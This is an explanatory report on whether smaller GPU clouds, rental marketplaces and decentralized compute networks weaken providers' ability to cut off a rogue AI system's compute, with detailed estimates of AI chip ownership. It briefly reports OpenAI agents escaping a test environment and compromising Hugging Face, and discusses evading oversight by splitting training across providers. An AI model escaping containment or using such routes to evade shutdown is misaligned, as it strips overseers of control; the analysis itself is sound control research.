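# Smaller GPU clouds, rental marketplaces and decentralized compute networks as limits on cutting off an AI system's compute

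## What does terminating compute mean, and why does the number of providers matter?

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Some AI developers own their chips, but more commonly they rent them over the internet from a compute provider, a company that sells access to computing power ("compute"). The provider can stop a customer's AI system by closing the customer's account and stopping the workloads that run under it, which is called termination. People who work on AI safety see termination as a fallback against misuse and against a rogue AI system, meaning one that runs outside its developer's or operator's control. How well it works depends a good deal on how many other companies could run the same system and whether they would.

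### What a provider does when it closes an account

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. It does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of one or more chips, and even then it only turns input into output. An ordinary program has to give it input, collect its output and carry out any action, such as sending an email or running code. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, emphasizes this division. A model can write that it refuses shutdown, but the refusal has no effect unless the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection stops the program, whatever the model writes.

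Providers can also take milder steps. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models already in use, describes a platform first limiting a customer's rate of use, then suspending that customer, and shutting itself down only under catastrophic conditions. The owner of a single machine can also cut off guests who run jobs on it. In *GPUnion* (2025), a prototype for sharing GPUs across a university campus, a small program on each owner's machine includes a local kill switch. When the owner triggers it, the guest has a grace period to save a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state from which it can resume, before the job ends.

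Termination stops a running program but does not erase copies of the model, such as a checkpoint, that the customer keeps elsewhere. Anyone with such a copy can run it again on suitable hardware if the hardware's owner accepts them as a customer. Termination may still be useful. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts data centres among the "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system, alongside networks, power, production and robots. In his scheme, a system can be contained while a remnant survives, as long as the remnant can no longer operate freely. Responders must still deal with the remnant before they lift the containment, because a dormant copy could otherwise restart the incident. Evidence that a system's scale has been cut sharply is therefore only weak evidence that every copy has been removed.

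### Who rents out the chips

Four kinds of supplier matter. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by many counts, Oracle. Amazon, for example, rents out chips through Amazon Web Services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are cloud companies built mainly to rent out GPUs for AI. In both cases, a single company normally controls the account and the machines, so it can cut off a customer's access to them on its own.

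In a rental marketplace, such as Vast.ai, one company runs the platform and independent owners rent their GPUs to strangers through it. A blockchain compute network, such as Akash, records offers, leases and payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, whereas a marketplace would use its own database. Each machine still has an owner who can unplug it, but it is less clear whether anybody can cut off one customer across the whole network.

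There can be more brands than independent parties behind them. *Impossible Cloud Network* (2025), a paper from a project building a decentralised cloud, says that many projects that look decentralised depend on a few cloud providers. The project sells an alternative to those providers, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is still a good reason to count the owners of hardware rather than the websites that offer it.

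Owners hold many different chips, so comparing their computing power requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses an AI chip's computing speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre GPU. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit doesn't include how much memory a chip has or how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. A thousand H100-equivalents spread across a thousand homes therefore count the same as a thousand in one data centre, even though the chips in the data centre are much more useful together because they can exchange data faster.

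### The argument from 2024

The standard case for intervening through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, early 2024), which compared chips with the other ingredients of AI and named four properties that make chips easier to govern.

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training and deployment need big buildings with heavy power and cooling. The authors cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.
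- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, crudely by pulling the network cable. One user's computation also takes up capacity that another cannot use at the same time. A published algorithm or dataset has neither feature, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design, and a few large firms dominated cloud computing.

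Concentration among chip makers helps a government control new sales, but it does little to stop a system running on chips that somebody bought two years ago, because the maker ordinarily cannot switch them off. Termination requires concentration among the *holders* of chips, and cloud computing is only one link in the supply chain that Sastry and colleagues describe. TSMC could keep its position while the chips it makes spread across hundreds of owners.

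A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, much as banks do in policing money laundering. Providers would secure the models on their machines, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by restricting access. The paper rated cutting off an account "highly feasible", since providers control their hardware physically and through software and already use this power widely. To cut off a particular model, however, providers would have to look at the customer's code or data, which they generally avoid for reasons of confidentiality. A provider can therefore close an account it has reason to distrust, but it cannot easily search its data centres for a named model and stop every instance.

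The proposal explicitly relied on compute being concentrated among a few providers. Heim and colleagues worried about "structuring", a term from finance for splitting a transaction into pieces too small to report. An AI developer could likewise split a training run across providers so that none sees enough computation to raise an alarm. Part of their answer was that this would require many large providers. If regulators set the reporting threshold slightly above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the developer must find more than ten providers, each with an enormous amount of spare capacity, and coordinate them unnoticed. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that too few such providers existed, but their argument weakens as the number grows.

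The legal setting has also changed since Heim and colleagues used US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as their case study. The order called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as rescinded. Perez, writing in October 2026, found that no American instrument specific to AI grants the power to halt a system in operation, and that only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed across several jurisdictions contain binding requirements on stopping. A US provider may still terminate a customer's access under its own terms of service, but this is mostly its own choice, and another provider may choose differently.

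### When refusal becomes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point held by so few parties that their refusal denies a resource to everyone who depends on it. Three conditions have to hold before termination works as one:

1. Few parties hold the resource.
2. The customer can find no substitute within the time that matters.
3. The holders can recognise the customer they mean to refuse.

Fragmentation makes the first condition harder to meet, as an invented example shows. Suppose a market is divided equally among providers, and each one independently recognises and refuses an unwanted customer 95 percent of the time. The chance that all of them refuse is about 77 percent with five providers (0.95⁵) and about 8 percent with fifty (0.95⁵⁰). The expected cut in scale is the same in both markets, because the customer can reach 5 percent of total capacity on average. Real providers do not decide independently.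 A shared blacklist would raise the odds of a complete refusal, while a forged identity good enough to fool one provider may fool most of them.

Whether other providers can replace a lost one depends on how soon the compute is needed and what it is needed for, as well as on how many providers there are. A system that must be back online within the hour has fewer options than a developer who can wait a month, and a thousand gaming GPUs can't replace a training cluster. Moving between suppliers has become easier for at least part of the market. *Agora* (2025), a study of GPU pricing, surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found fine-grained billing, sometimes by the second, mainly in their self-service offers. *Agora* describes the customers of these offers as price-sensitive and easy to lure away. Someone who loses an account would presumably try self-service offers first.

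The condition people most easily forget is recognition, meaning that a provider must be able to tell which customer to cut off. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Weeks later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, nobody outside OpenAI could have told a provider whose account to close. A cloud company that cannot tell its customers apart would likewise have to refuse everybody or nobody, although neither case concerned a cloud company's customer checks.

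Fragmentation does not have to weaken recognition. A thousand small providers could all run know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is before serving them, and could share what they learn. They would need to share it, because a customer who spreads work over many accounts shows each provider only part of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, adds that using any off switch must not create a greater hazard than the one it ends. This requirement favours providers that can stop one customer over any plan that amounts to switching off a region's data centres.

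### Three levels of capacity

How far these conditions hold depends on what the hardware is for. "Frontier-relevant capacity" can mean enough hardware to train a leading model, to serve such a model to many users, or to run at least one copy of it. These amounts differ by several orders of magnitude.

Training a leading model needs the most compute. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations, a figure chosen to cover the next generation of models. An H100 GPU performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. A node, meaning one server or tightly linked group at one site, typically has eight GPUs and would need about 400 years at full speed to reach the threshold. The order also set a reporting threshold for hardware, at 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size equals about 100,000 H100s and would reach the training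 threshold in twelve days.

The chips must also exchange data constantly, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs required them to be in one place. A year later, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cited two leading models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, that developers had trained across several data centres. A single company coordinated the work in each case, so this change affects how easily outsiders can detect a training run more than how many parties would have to agree to stop it. Even Toth and Oprisa (2026), who propose training on scattered machines in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, begin by acknowledging that access to dense, centrally controlled clusters increasingly shapes frontier training. Refusals by a few providers could still do great damage to a project at this level.

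Serving a model to many users also takes a lot of hardware, but the work is much easier to divide. Each copy answers its own users and has little need to communicate with the others, so an operator can spread copies over many nodes and owners. The difficulty is getting enough hardware in total. Kryś and colleagues made this point about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They argued that releasing the weights does not give everybody the capability at once, because running such a model at scale still takes specialised chips that usually sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can pay. They saw that need as a remaining point of intervention, and warned that a true peer-to-peer network, with no central coordinator, might remove it. If a service with many users lost a large provider, it would shrink, and its recovery would depend on how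 much spare capacity the remaining owners have and how quickly they will rent it out.

Running a single copy of a model takes the least compute. Depending on the model's size, it may need a single card, one node or several. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for pooling people's idle GPUs, first targets jobs whose models fit on one consumer GPU. Such models are much smaller than the leading ones, though what one consumer GPU can run changes over time. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, which would let many more people afford it. All three conditions for a chokepoint look weak for a single copy, because there are many possible hosts, one machine can replace another, and a customer who rents a single server gives a provider little reason to investigate.

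Even Sastry and colleagues, who made the case for compute governance, wrote that individual copies of an AI system need so little compute that finding the computers they run on would be extremely difficult. They recommended leaving small-scale computing out of regulation altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centres as fairly straightforward, and shutting down one that has spread widely across personal computers as much harder. Smaller clouds, marketplaces and blockchain networks lie between those two cases. Much of their hardware is data-centre grade, but it belongs to many more owners than the hyperscalers' hardware does. Its importance depends first on how much of it there is.

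## How much AI compute is owned outside the largest providers?

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Everyone else owned 29 percent, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Ownership therefore became more concentrated in the hyperscalers over those two years, even though the smaller GPU clouds grew rapidly.

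Epoch has not yet published a figure for any later quarter. It left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis because the data were not final, and its *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its publications with entries up to November 2026, still shows the figure for the end of 2025. A year can make a large difference in this market, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

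### From sales figures to owners

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by average prices. It then converts each type into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. The data cover Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips.

Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia matters most, since its chips make up most of the world's AI compute and its customers are the most varied. Nvidia has told investors several times that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Epoch divides that half among the companies with the help of analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted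 for roughly 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for roughly 13 percent, Amazon and Google for roughly 9 percent each, and Oracle for roughly 7 to 8 percent.

Revenue shares slightly understate the hyperscalers' share of chips because big buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

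The five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia compute but 71 percent of AI compute overall, and much of the difference comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI assigns every TPU up to the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs supply almost 4 million of those 5 million.

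Epoch AI puts compute that it cannot assign to a named owner in a category called "Other". Because this category is a remainder, errors in the estimates for named companies can also affect it. One such error probably explains why lower figures for the hyperscalers' share are still in circulation. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (10 April 2026) gave "more than 60%", and Epoch AI's newsletter gave about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. On 15 April, Epoch AI corrected its data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Adding 1 million to a total of 20 million lowers a 71 percent share to about 68 percent, which fits both older figures. Epoch's launch post now gives "over 70%".

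The count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, though Epoch AI notes that these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. It also leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and everything sold before 2022. The most important gap for termination is consumer hardware, because gaming cards are not data-centre GPUs and so are not counted, even when their owners rent them out.

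The count also doesn't give the location of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a separate database, built from satellite images and permits, that covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. For the rest, Epoch has an estimate of the total and often of the owner, but hasn't identified the buildings that house it.

### Chips sold and chips running

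Converting shares into amounts requires a world total, and two are in use, one for chips sold and one for chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those were not yet installed or were waiting for power. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. That favours the 16 million estimate, although a chip maker may book a sale when the chips reach a server manufacturer, well before any cloud company receives them.

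An older total, also based on chip sales, is easy to confuse with the count of running chips because the two numbers are similar. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported this total, which dates from 8 January 2026. Chip makers had not yet published their results for the last quarter of 2025, so the total probably misses many of that quarter's chips.

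The five hyperscalers' 71 percent is a share of chips sold, which leaves other owners with about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If running chips were split the same way, other owners had about 4.6 million out of a total of 16 million, or 3.5 million out of a total of 12 million.

The amount of compute outside the hyperscalers has grown even though its share of the world total has fallen. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so it was below 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and lower still in the first quarter of that year. The 37 percent outside the hyperscalers in that quarter was less than 2.5 million. The compute that a customer could in principle find elsewhere therefore more than doubled in under two years. Any projection is guesswork, but if sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the world total would pass 50 million by the end of the year, and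 an unchanged 29 percent share outside the hyperscalers would be around 15 million.

### Who owns the other 29 percent

Epoch can put names or nationalities to nearly half of it.

Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world total. *Weekly* (2026), a chip industry newsletter, reports a more exact Epoch figure of roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from roughly 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. Epoch counts all buyers in mainland China in this category, whether or not they have ties to the state, but excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

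CoreWeave comes next, and its estimate is unusually well grounded because the company publishes its power capacity. It ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs on 360 megawatts. The capacity it added that year works out to 1,472 watts per GPU, including the GPU's share of the server equipment. By the end of 2025 it had 850 megawatts. Epoch divides the power added in 2025 by the higher consumption of newer chips and estimates a total fleet of about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch multiplies the fleet by plausible rental prices and gets $4.93 billion of revenue for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave earned. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed bring the total to about 852,000 H100-equivalents. This last step is less reliable because Epoch adds 79,000 GPUs to 497,000 and reports a total of about 520,000. The sums come much closer to matching if the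 79,000 are H100-equivalents.

The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. A later, undated figure from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 alone at 1,475,000, making it the largest AI data centre by compute that Epoch knows of. The carmaker Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 in September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips into H100-equivalents.

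These owners account for about 2.7 million of the 5.8 million. The remaining 3.1 million, about 16 percent of the world's AI compute, belong to owners whom Epoch doesn't list. A second calculation gives a similar number. Epoch's methodology leaves roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute unassigned. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts all Nvidia compute at over 13 million H100-equivalents, so the unassigned quarter is about 3.3 million. Both calculations use the same data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

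Epoch thinks neoclouds may own more than half of this unlisted Nvidia compute. It says there are at least dozens of them, with Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the larger ones. If they owned half of it, neoclouds including CoreWeave had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world total. If they owned all of it, the total for neoclouds was around 4 million. The other unlisted owners include companies that buy hardware to keep their data private, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories. Nvidia also reports revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects brought in about 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Most are owned by companies, many of which are neoclouds, so adding this category to the neoclouds would count some chips twice.

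How the unlisted compute is divided among its owners matters as much as its size, but the evidence is thin. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to computing power, those fifteen had less than 852,000 H100-equivalents in total. Neoclouds could then own most of the unlisted Nvidia compute only if much of it belonged to even smaller companies, or to companies in Asia and elsewhere. Either would make it harder to get every owner to refuse the same customer. But CoreWeave has an interest in the comparison, and Epoch reports it without endorsing it.

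Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in breach of US export controls through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It assumes that none of them came from sales to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and most appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The smuggled chips must therefore be mostly in the unlisted group, and could make up between a tenth and half of it. A separate Epoch analysis of customs records traces about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 to China, including chips that China makes itself. Adding the median smuggling estimate to China's official holdings gives a similar share, 9 percent of the total at the end of 2025. A government that wanted every owner to refuse a customer would not know who holds the smuggled chips, and the holders would have little reason to cooperate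 with Washington.

Epoch has no separate category for rental marketplaces or blockchain compute networks. It counts a data-centre GPU offered on such a platform under whoever bought it, perhaps a neocloud, and it doesn't count gaming cards. The 29 percent therefore doesn't measure the size of these platforms or set an upper limit on it.

### Owning, renting and using

Ownership is the right place to start when studying termination, because Epoch judges it informally by which company *controls* the hardware, not by strict legal criteria. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's, and the cloud company can also close the developer's account.

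Even so, several companies can be involved with the same machines. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch assigns the chips to Oracle. Oracle could end OpenAI's access by closing an account, whereas the site's owners could presumably do so only by shutting down the building. Microsoft also rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so a neocloud may know only that Microsoft is using its machines.

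Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it. The medians are:

- 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI
- 1.58 million for Google DeepMind
- 1.19 million for Anthropic
- 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs
- 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called

The ranges are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result. Anthropic's figure relies largely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

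OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together use about 3.5 million H100-equivalents of compute. An earlier Epoch estimate, from May 2026, was under 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the compute then running, depending on how long installation takes. With DeepMind and Meta's laboratory included, the five developers probably used less than half of the total. The rest of the world's AI chips were used for tasks such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements, running open-weight models and serving smaller AI companies. Most of these chips were presumably busy and therefore unavailable for a terminated customer to rent.

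The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents are twice CoreWeave's entire fleet and more than half of what the unlisted owners had. If its main providers stopped renting to it, OpenAI could not replace that much compute from smaller suppliers without displacing a large share of their customers. Even one percent of the unlisted compute is about 31,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 4,000 nodes of eight H100s.

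Some users are buying their own chips, which no provider can cut off. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, and Epoch expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026 if current projections hold. SpaceX, by contrast, has become a provider. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, and it also rents capacity to Google.

Many of the hyperscalers' chips aren't for rent. Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud division, and Google says that only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Subtracting Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents and half of Google's 5 million from the hyperscalers' 14.2 million leaves at most 9.4 million for cloud customers, and Microsoft and Amazon use part of that themselves. Owners other than the hyperscalers also keep many chips for their own work. Epoch doesn't publish a split for the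 rental market, so the hyperscalers' share of the compute that customers can rent could be higher or lower than 71 percent.

### Why neocloud revenue can soar while the hyperscalers' share rises

Hyperscalers held 71 percent of chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, although neocloud revenue was growing quickly. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) reports that neoclouds took in $9 billion that quarter, up 223 percent from a year earlier, and more than $25 billion in 2025 as a whole.

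CoreWeave's AI compute slightly more than tripled, from about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 781,000 a year later. The world's stock of AI compute also tripled, so CoreWeave's share stayed about the same.

The hyperscalers also have a source of chips that neoclouds lack. Nvidia sells nearly half of its data-centre products to customers other than hyperscalers, but until the end of 2025 almost all TPU and Trainium chips went to Google or Amazon. These chips increase the hyperscalers' share of compute even if neoclouds lose no customers.

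A company's share of cloud revenue can also differ from its share of chips. A neocloud rents out its chips, so nearly all of them contribute to its sales. When Meta uses a GPU to rank posts, the income counts as advertising rather than cloud revenue. Some neocloud revenue also comes from hyperscalers renting chips.

The hyperscalers' share of AI compute could have risen or fallen since the last estimate. Nvidia's sales suggest that it started to fall at the end of 2025. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers had led its growth, and Epoch lowered its figure for the five companies' combined share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to 53 percent. TPU shipments, however, would raise the hyperscalers' share. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter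 before, though some of these may belong to Anthropic.

Forecasts of neocloud revenue don't help much in estimating how much AI compute is owned outside the largest providers. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects neoclouds to take 20 percent of a $267 billion market for AI cloud services by 2030, or about $53 billion. Synergy expects neocloud revenue to grow 58 percent a year and reach almost $400 billion in 2031. That implies about $250 billion in 2030, nearly as much as Gartner forecasts for the entire market. Gartner's $53 billion is also only about 50 percent more than the annual rate neoclouds had already reached in late 2025 by Synergy's count. The two companies must be counting different things, because differences in optimism can hardly explain a gap this wide.

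Synergy's category looks broad. It includes AI platforms and data-centre capacity as well as GPU rental, and Synergy doesn't make clear whether it also includes revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it discusses as a related group. CoreWeave is larger than its next fifteen Western rivals combined, yet its $5.1 billion in revenue is only about a fifth of Synergy's figure for 2025. That is hard to explain unless much of the money comes from Asia or from something other than renting out GPUs. The revenue figures are good evidence that demand for alternatives to the hyperscalers is growing fast, but they can't be converted into a number of chips.

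### Capacity by type of owner

The table below covers chips sold by the end of 2025, which total about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. "Measured" means the owner reported the number, and "estimated" means the number comes from Epoch's models or from simple arithmetic on their results.

| Type of owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14.2 million | 71% | Estimated |
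| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1.16 million | just over 5% | Estimated |
| CoreWeave | about 852,000, of which 781,000 installed | 4% | Estimated from measured power capacity |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% | Estimated from the capacity of its data centres |
| Tesla | 120,000 (September 2025) | under 1% | Measured, by Tesla's own conversion |
| All unlisted owners together | about 3.1 million | 16% | Estimated as a remainder |
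| – smuggled chips in China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3% (1% to 8%) | Estimated, very uncertain |
| – neoclouds other than CoreWeave | possibly more than half of the unlisted compute | unknown | Unknown |
| – other companies and research institutions | unknown | unknown | Unknown |
| Data-centre GPUs on rental marketplaces and blockchain networks | counted under their various owners | unknown | Unknown |
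| Consumer gaming cards | outside the count | none | Unknown |

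## How independent are the smaller GPU clouds?

Neoclouds may have owned between an eighth and a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That capacity makes it harder to cut off an AI system's compute only if neoclouds would serve a customer whom the largest providers had refused, and if they have machines available. The number of neoclouds is a poor guide to either, because two of the best-documented ones, CoreWeave and Nebius, have promised most of their capacity to a handful of very large companies, and some of the others don't own the machines they offer.

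### From a signed contract to a running machine

CoreWeave usually signs a large customer before it buys the chips. An AI developer or hyperscaler commits to rent capacity for several years. CoreWeave borrows against that commitment, orders GPUs, leases a building with enough electricity and installs the machines. It then repays the lenders from the customer's payments. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier.

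Much of the borrowing takes the form of delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum and the borrower takes it in instalments as needed. For earlier loans of this kind, CoreWeave pledged customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. A newer loan, described in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), runs for about five years but allows shorter contracts, so the lenders are also betting that CoreWeave can rent the machines out again when the first customers leave. CoreWeave's total debt was $24.9 billion at the end of March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and close to $47 billion by November, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

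Customers increasingly pay for the machines in advance. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that owned the Russian internet business Yandex until 2024, got prepayments on more than 90 percent of the contract value it signed in the third quarter of 2026. Zacks Equity Research's *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) reports that these prepayments exceeded the capital cost of serving the contracts, whereas prepayments in the previous quarter had covered 50 to 60 percent of that cost. Nebius still owns these machines, but taking them away from a customer who had prepaid would very likely cause a dispute over the money.

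Smaller GPU clouds often lease their data centres from other companies. CoreWeave operated in 43 data centres at the end of 2025, and its lease liabilities had reached $10 billion by March 2026. It now wants to build more sites itself to control its costs. Nebius had to lower its expectations for 2026 revenue because some of the space it was leasing from other companies, including later phases of a New Jersey site, was delayed until the first half of 2027. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) adds that the customer contracts for that space remain in force.

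A neocloud can rent out whatever capacity its long contracts don't cover on shorter terms, and a customer fleeing another provider would look for this capacity first. There may be very little of it. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as sold out in August 2026, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026). In November he told analysts that CoreWeave could sell everything to waiting buyers but had chosen to hold some back.

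### CoreWeave and Nebius in late 2026

The table's figures come mainly from the results that CoreWeave (2026) and Nebius (2026) published in November. The spending forecasts are from Gulf News and ServerNews, and the figures for Nebius's contracted power and future revenue are from ServerNews. The figure for Nebius's connected power is a planned one from a year earlier, reported in Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025).

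| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | $981 million |
| Power in use | over 1.7 gigawatts | 0.8 to 1 gigawatt planned for the end of 2026 |
| Power under contract | over 4.6 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts |
| Future revenue under contract | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Capital spending forecast for 2026 | $37 to $39 billion | $27 billion |

CoreWeave doubled its power in use during the first nine months of 2026. At Epoch AI's estimated ratio of computing power to electricity for the end of 2025, 1.7 gigawatts would support about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and probably more, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

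Nebius has almost as much power under contract as CoreWeave, but much of that power doesn't yet supply any chips, so revenue is a better guide to what is running. About $325 million of Nebius's quarterly revenue was a one-off from deals in which partners paid for the hardware. The rest was less than a fifth of CoreWeave's revenue.

### Whose capacity is it?

Microsoft accounted for 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, according to the company's filings. A second customer, which CoreWeave did not name, accounted for another 15 percent in 2024, according to stock market listing documents cited by Fortune (2025). Microsoft is itself a cloud provider, and so is Google, which SiliconANGLE (2025) also lists among CoreWeave's large customers.

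CoreWeave's future revenue comes from a wider group of customers. CoreWeave (2025) put OpenAI's total commitments at up to $22.4 billion and a new contract with Meta at up to $14.2 billion, so the two could make up as much as two-thirds of its $55.6 billion backlog at the time. By the end of 2025 no single customer made up more than 35 percent of the backlog, down from 85 percent at the start of the year. This diversification matters to CoreWeave's lenders, but it matters less for cutting off an AI system's compute, because the companies that replaced Microsoft in the backlog are also among the largest users of AI compute.

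Nebius publishes less about its customers' shares of revenue, at least in its headline results, but its contracts also suggest that it depends on a few large customers. S&P Global (2026) counted more than $45 billion of long-term agreements in June, including one with Meta for up to $27 billion. Microsoft's is worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion. At full value, these two contracts would account for nearly all of the total. Nebius has since signed multi-year agreements with three data and software companies, Databricks, Datadog and Snowflake.

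If each customer's share of CoreWeave's revenue roughly matches its share of the hardware, about two-thirds of CoreWeave's fleet served Microsoft in 2025, leaving about 260,000 of its 781,000 H100-equivalents for everyone else. A customer whom Microsoft refuses cannot use Microsoft's share of CoreWeave, so treating the two companies as separate alternatives counts much of CoreWeave's hardware twice.

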